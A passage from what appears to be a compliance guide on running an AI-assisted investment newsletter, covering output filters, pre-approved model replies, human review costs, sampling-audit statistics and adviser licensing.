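Separating the channels also makes filters more useful. If an output-only filter inspects only replies, it can block the 60/40 sentence every time without affecting Monday's issue. The operator can set a strict threshold for replies because the articles no longer pass through the filter.

The safest way to answer subscribers is to write the answers in advance. Suppose the operator approves 20 replies about billing, passwords and cancellations, plus one that declines to discuss investments. A language model reads each message and picks a reply by number, and ordinary software sends the approved text. If the model misunderstands a question about an inheritance, the subscriber might get unhelpful instructions for resetting her password, but she won't get investment advice. A lexical filter can enforce this restriction perfectly, because it only has to compare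 the outgoing text with the list of approved replies.

Letting the model write freely is far riskier. If 100 subscribers a week ask personal investment questions and 9.5% of them receive advice, as in the earlier example with a single try, the service sends nearly 500 advice messages a year. An exchange-level filter is a reasonable second layer for a system that should be declining such questions, but it is a poor substitute for declining them.

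### Human review and sampling audits

Human review takes little time for the newsletter's issues but a lot for replies. An editor who spends half an hour on each weekly issue works 26 hours a year, and may notice invented figures or a suspicious enthusiasm for one company, which the access controls cannot do. Reviewing 1,000 replies a week at two minutes each takes about 33 hours a week. *APPA* warns that compulsory approvals also cause fatigue, so a tired reviewer may start approving everything. An operator with many replies could send only the borderline ones to a person, but replies that the filter confidently misjudged as acceptable would still go out.

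To find those mistakes, the operator can audit a random sample of released messages. Suppose the true share of unlawful messages is r, and reviewers check n messages chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no unlawful messages is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the reviewers find none, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples this gives r ≈ 3/n. If 3,000 messages contain no misses, the rate is therefore below about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time.

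Even if the audit finds no misses, a service that sends a million different messages a year could still send up to about 1,000 unlawful ones, or 0.1%. A single miss in the sample would raise that limit to about 0.16%. At five minutes per message, the audit takes 250 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers label every message correctly. If they recognise only 70% of unlawful messages, finding none in a sample of 3,000 puts the true rate below about 0.14%, not 0.1%. They need to see the subscriber's question, or they may miss every reply that contains the 60/40 sentence.

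The operator should sample replies separately. If replies make up 5% of the messages the service sends, a random sample of 3,000 messages includes only about 150 replies, and finding no misses among them shows only that the miss rate for replies is below about 2%. The operator should also repeat the audit after changing the model or its instructions.

The structural controls don't need sampling, because a program can check for a few cents that all copies of an issue match and that every copy went out at the scheduled time.

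### Becoming a licensed adviser

A business that wants to answer personal questions about investments can register as an adviser. In the US, it would then have the same duties as a robo-adviser and would have to pay the cost of meeting them. US registration alone would not allow it to advise people in Britain or Australia.

A licence also reverses the purpose of the design, because a registered adviser has to know enough about a client to give suitable advice. The system must therefore read the client's record. If a swap test produced the same portfolio for a cautious 57-year-old and a 24-year-old who can afford large losses, the operator should worry that the software was ignoring both clients' records. Under the UK's targeted support, the suggestion should change when the customer's group changes and stay the same for everyone within a group.

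The operator could instead keep the newsletter impersonal and refer investment questions to an independent licensed adviser. This costs much less than registering, and subscribers still get help. But if the adviser pays for each referral, the operator has a financial reason to make readers feel they need an adviser, which weakens the operator's claim that the newsletter is disinterested.
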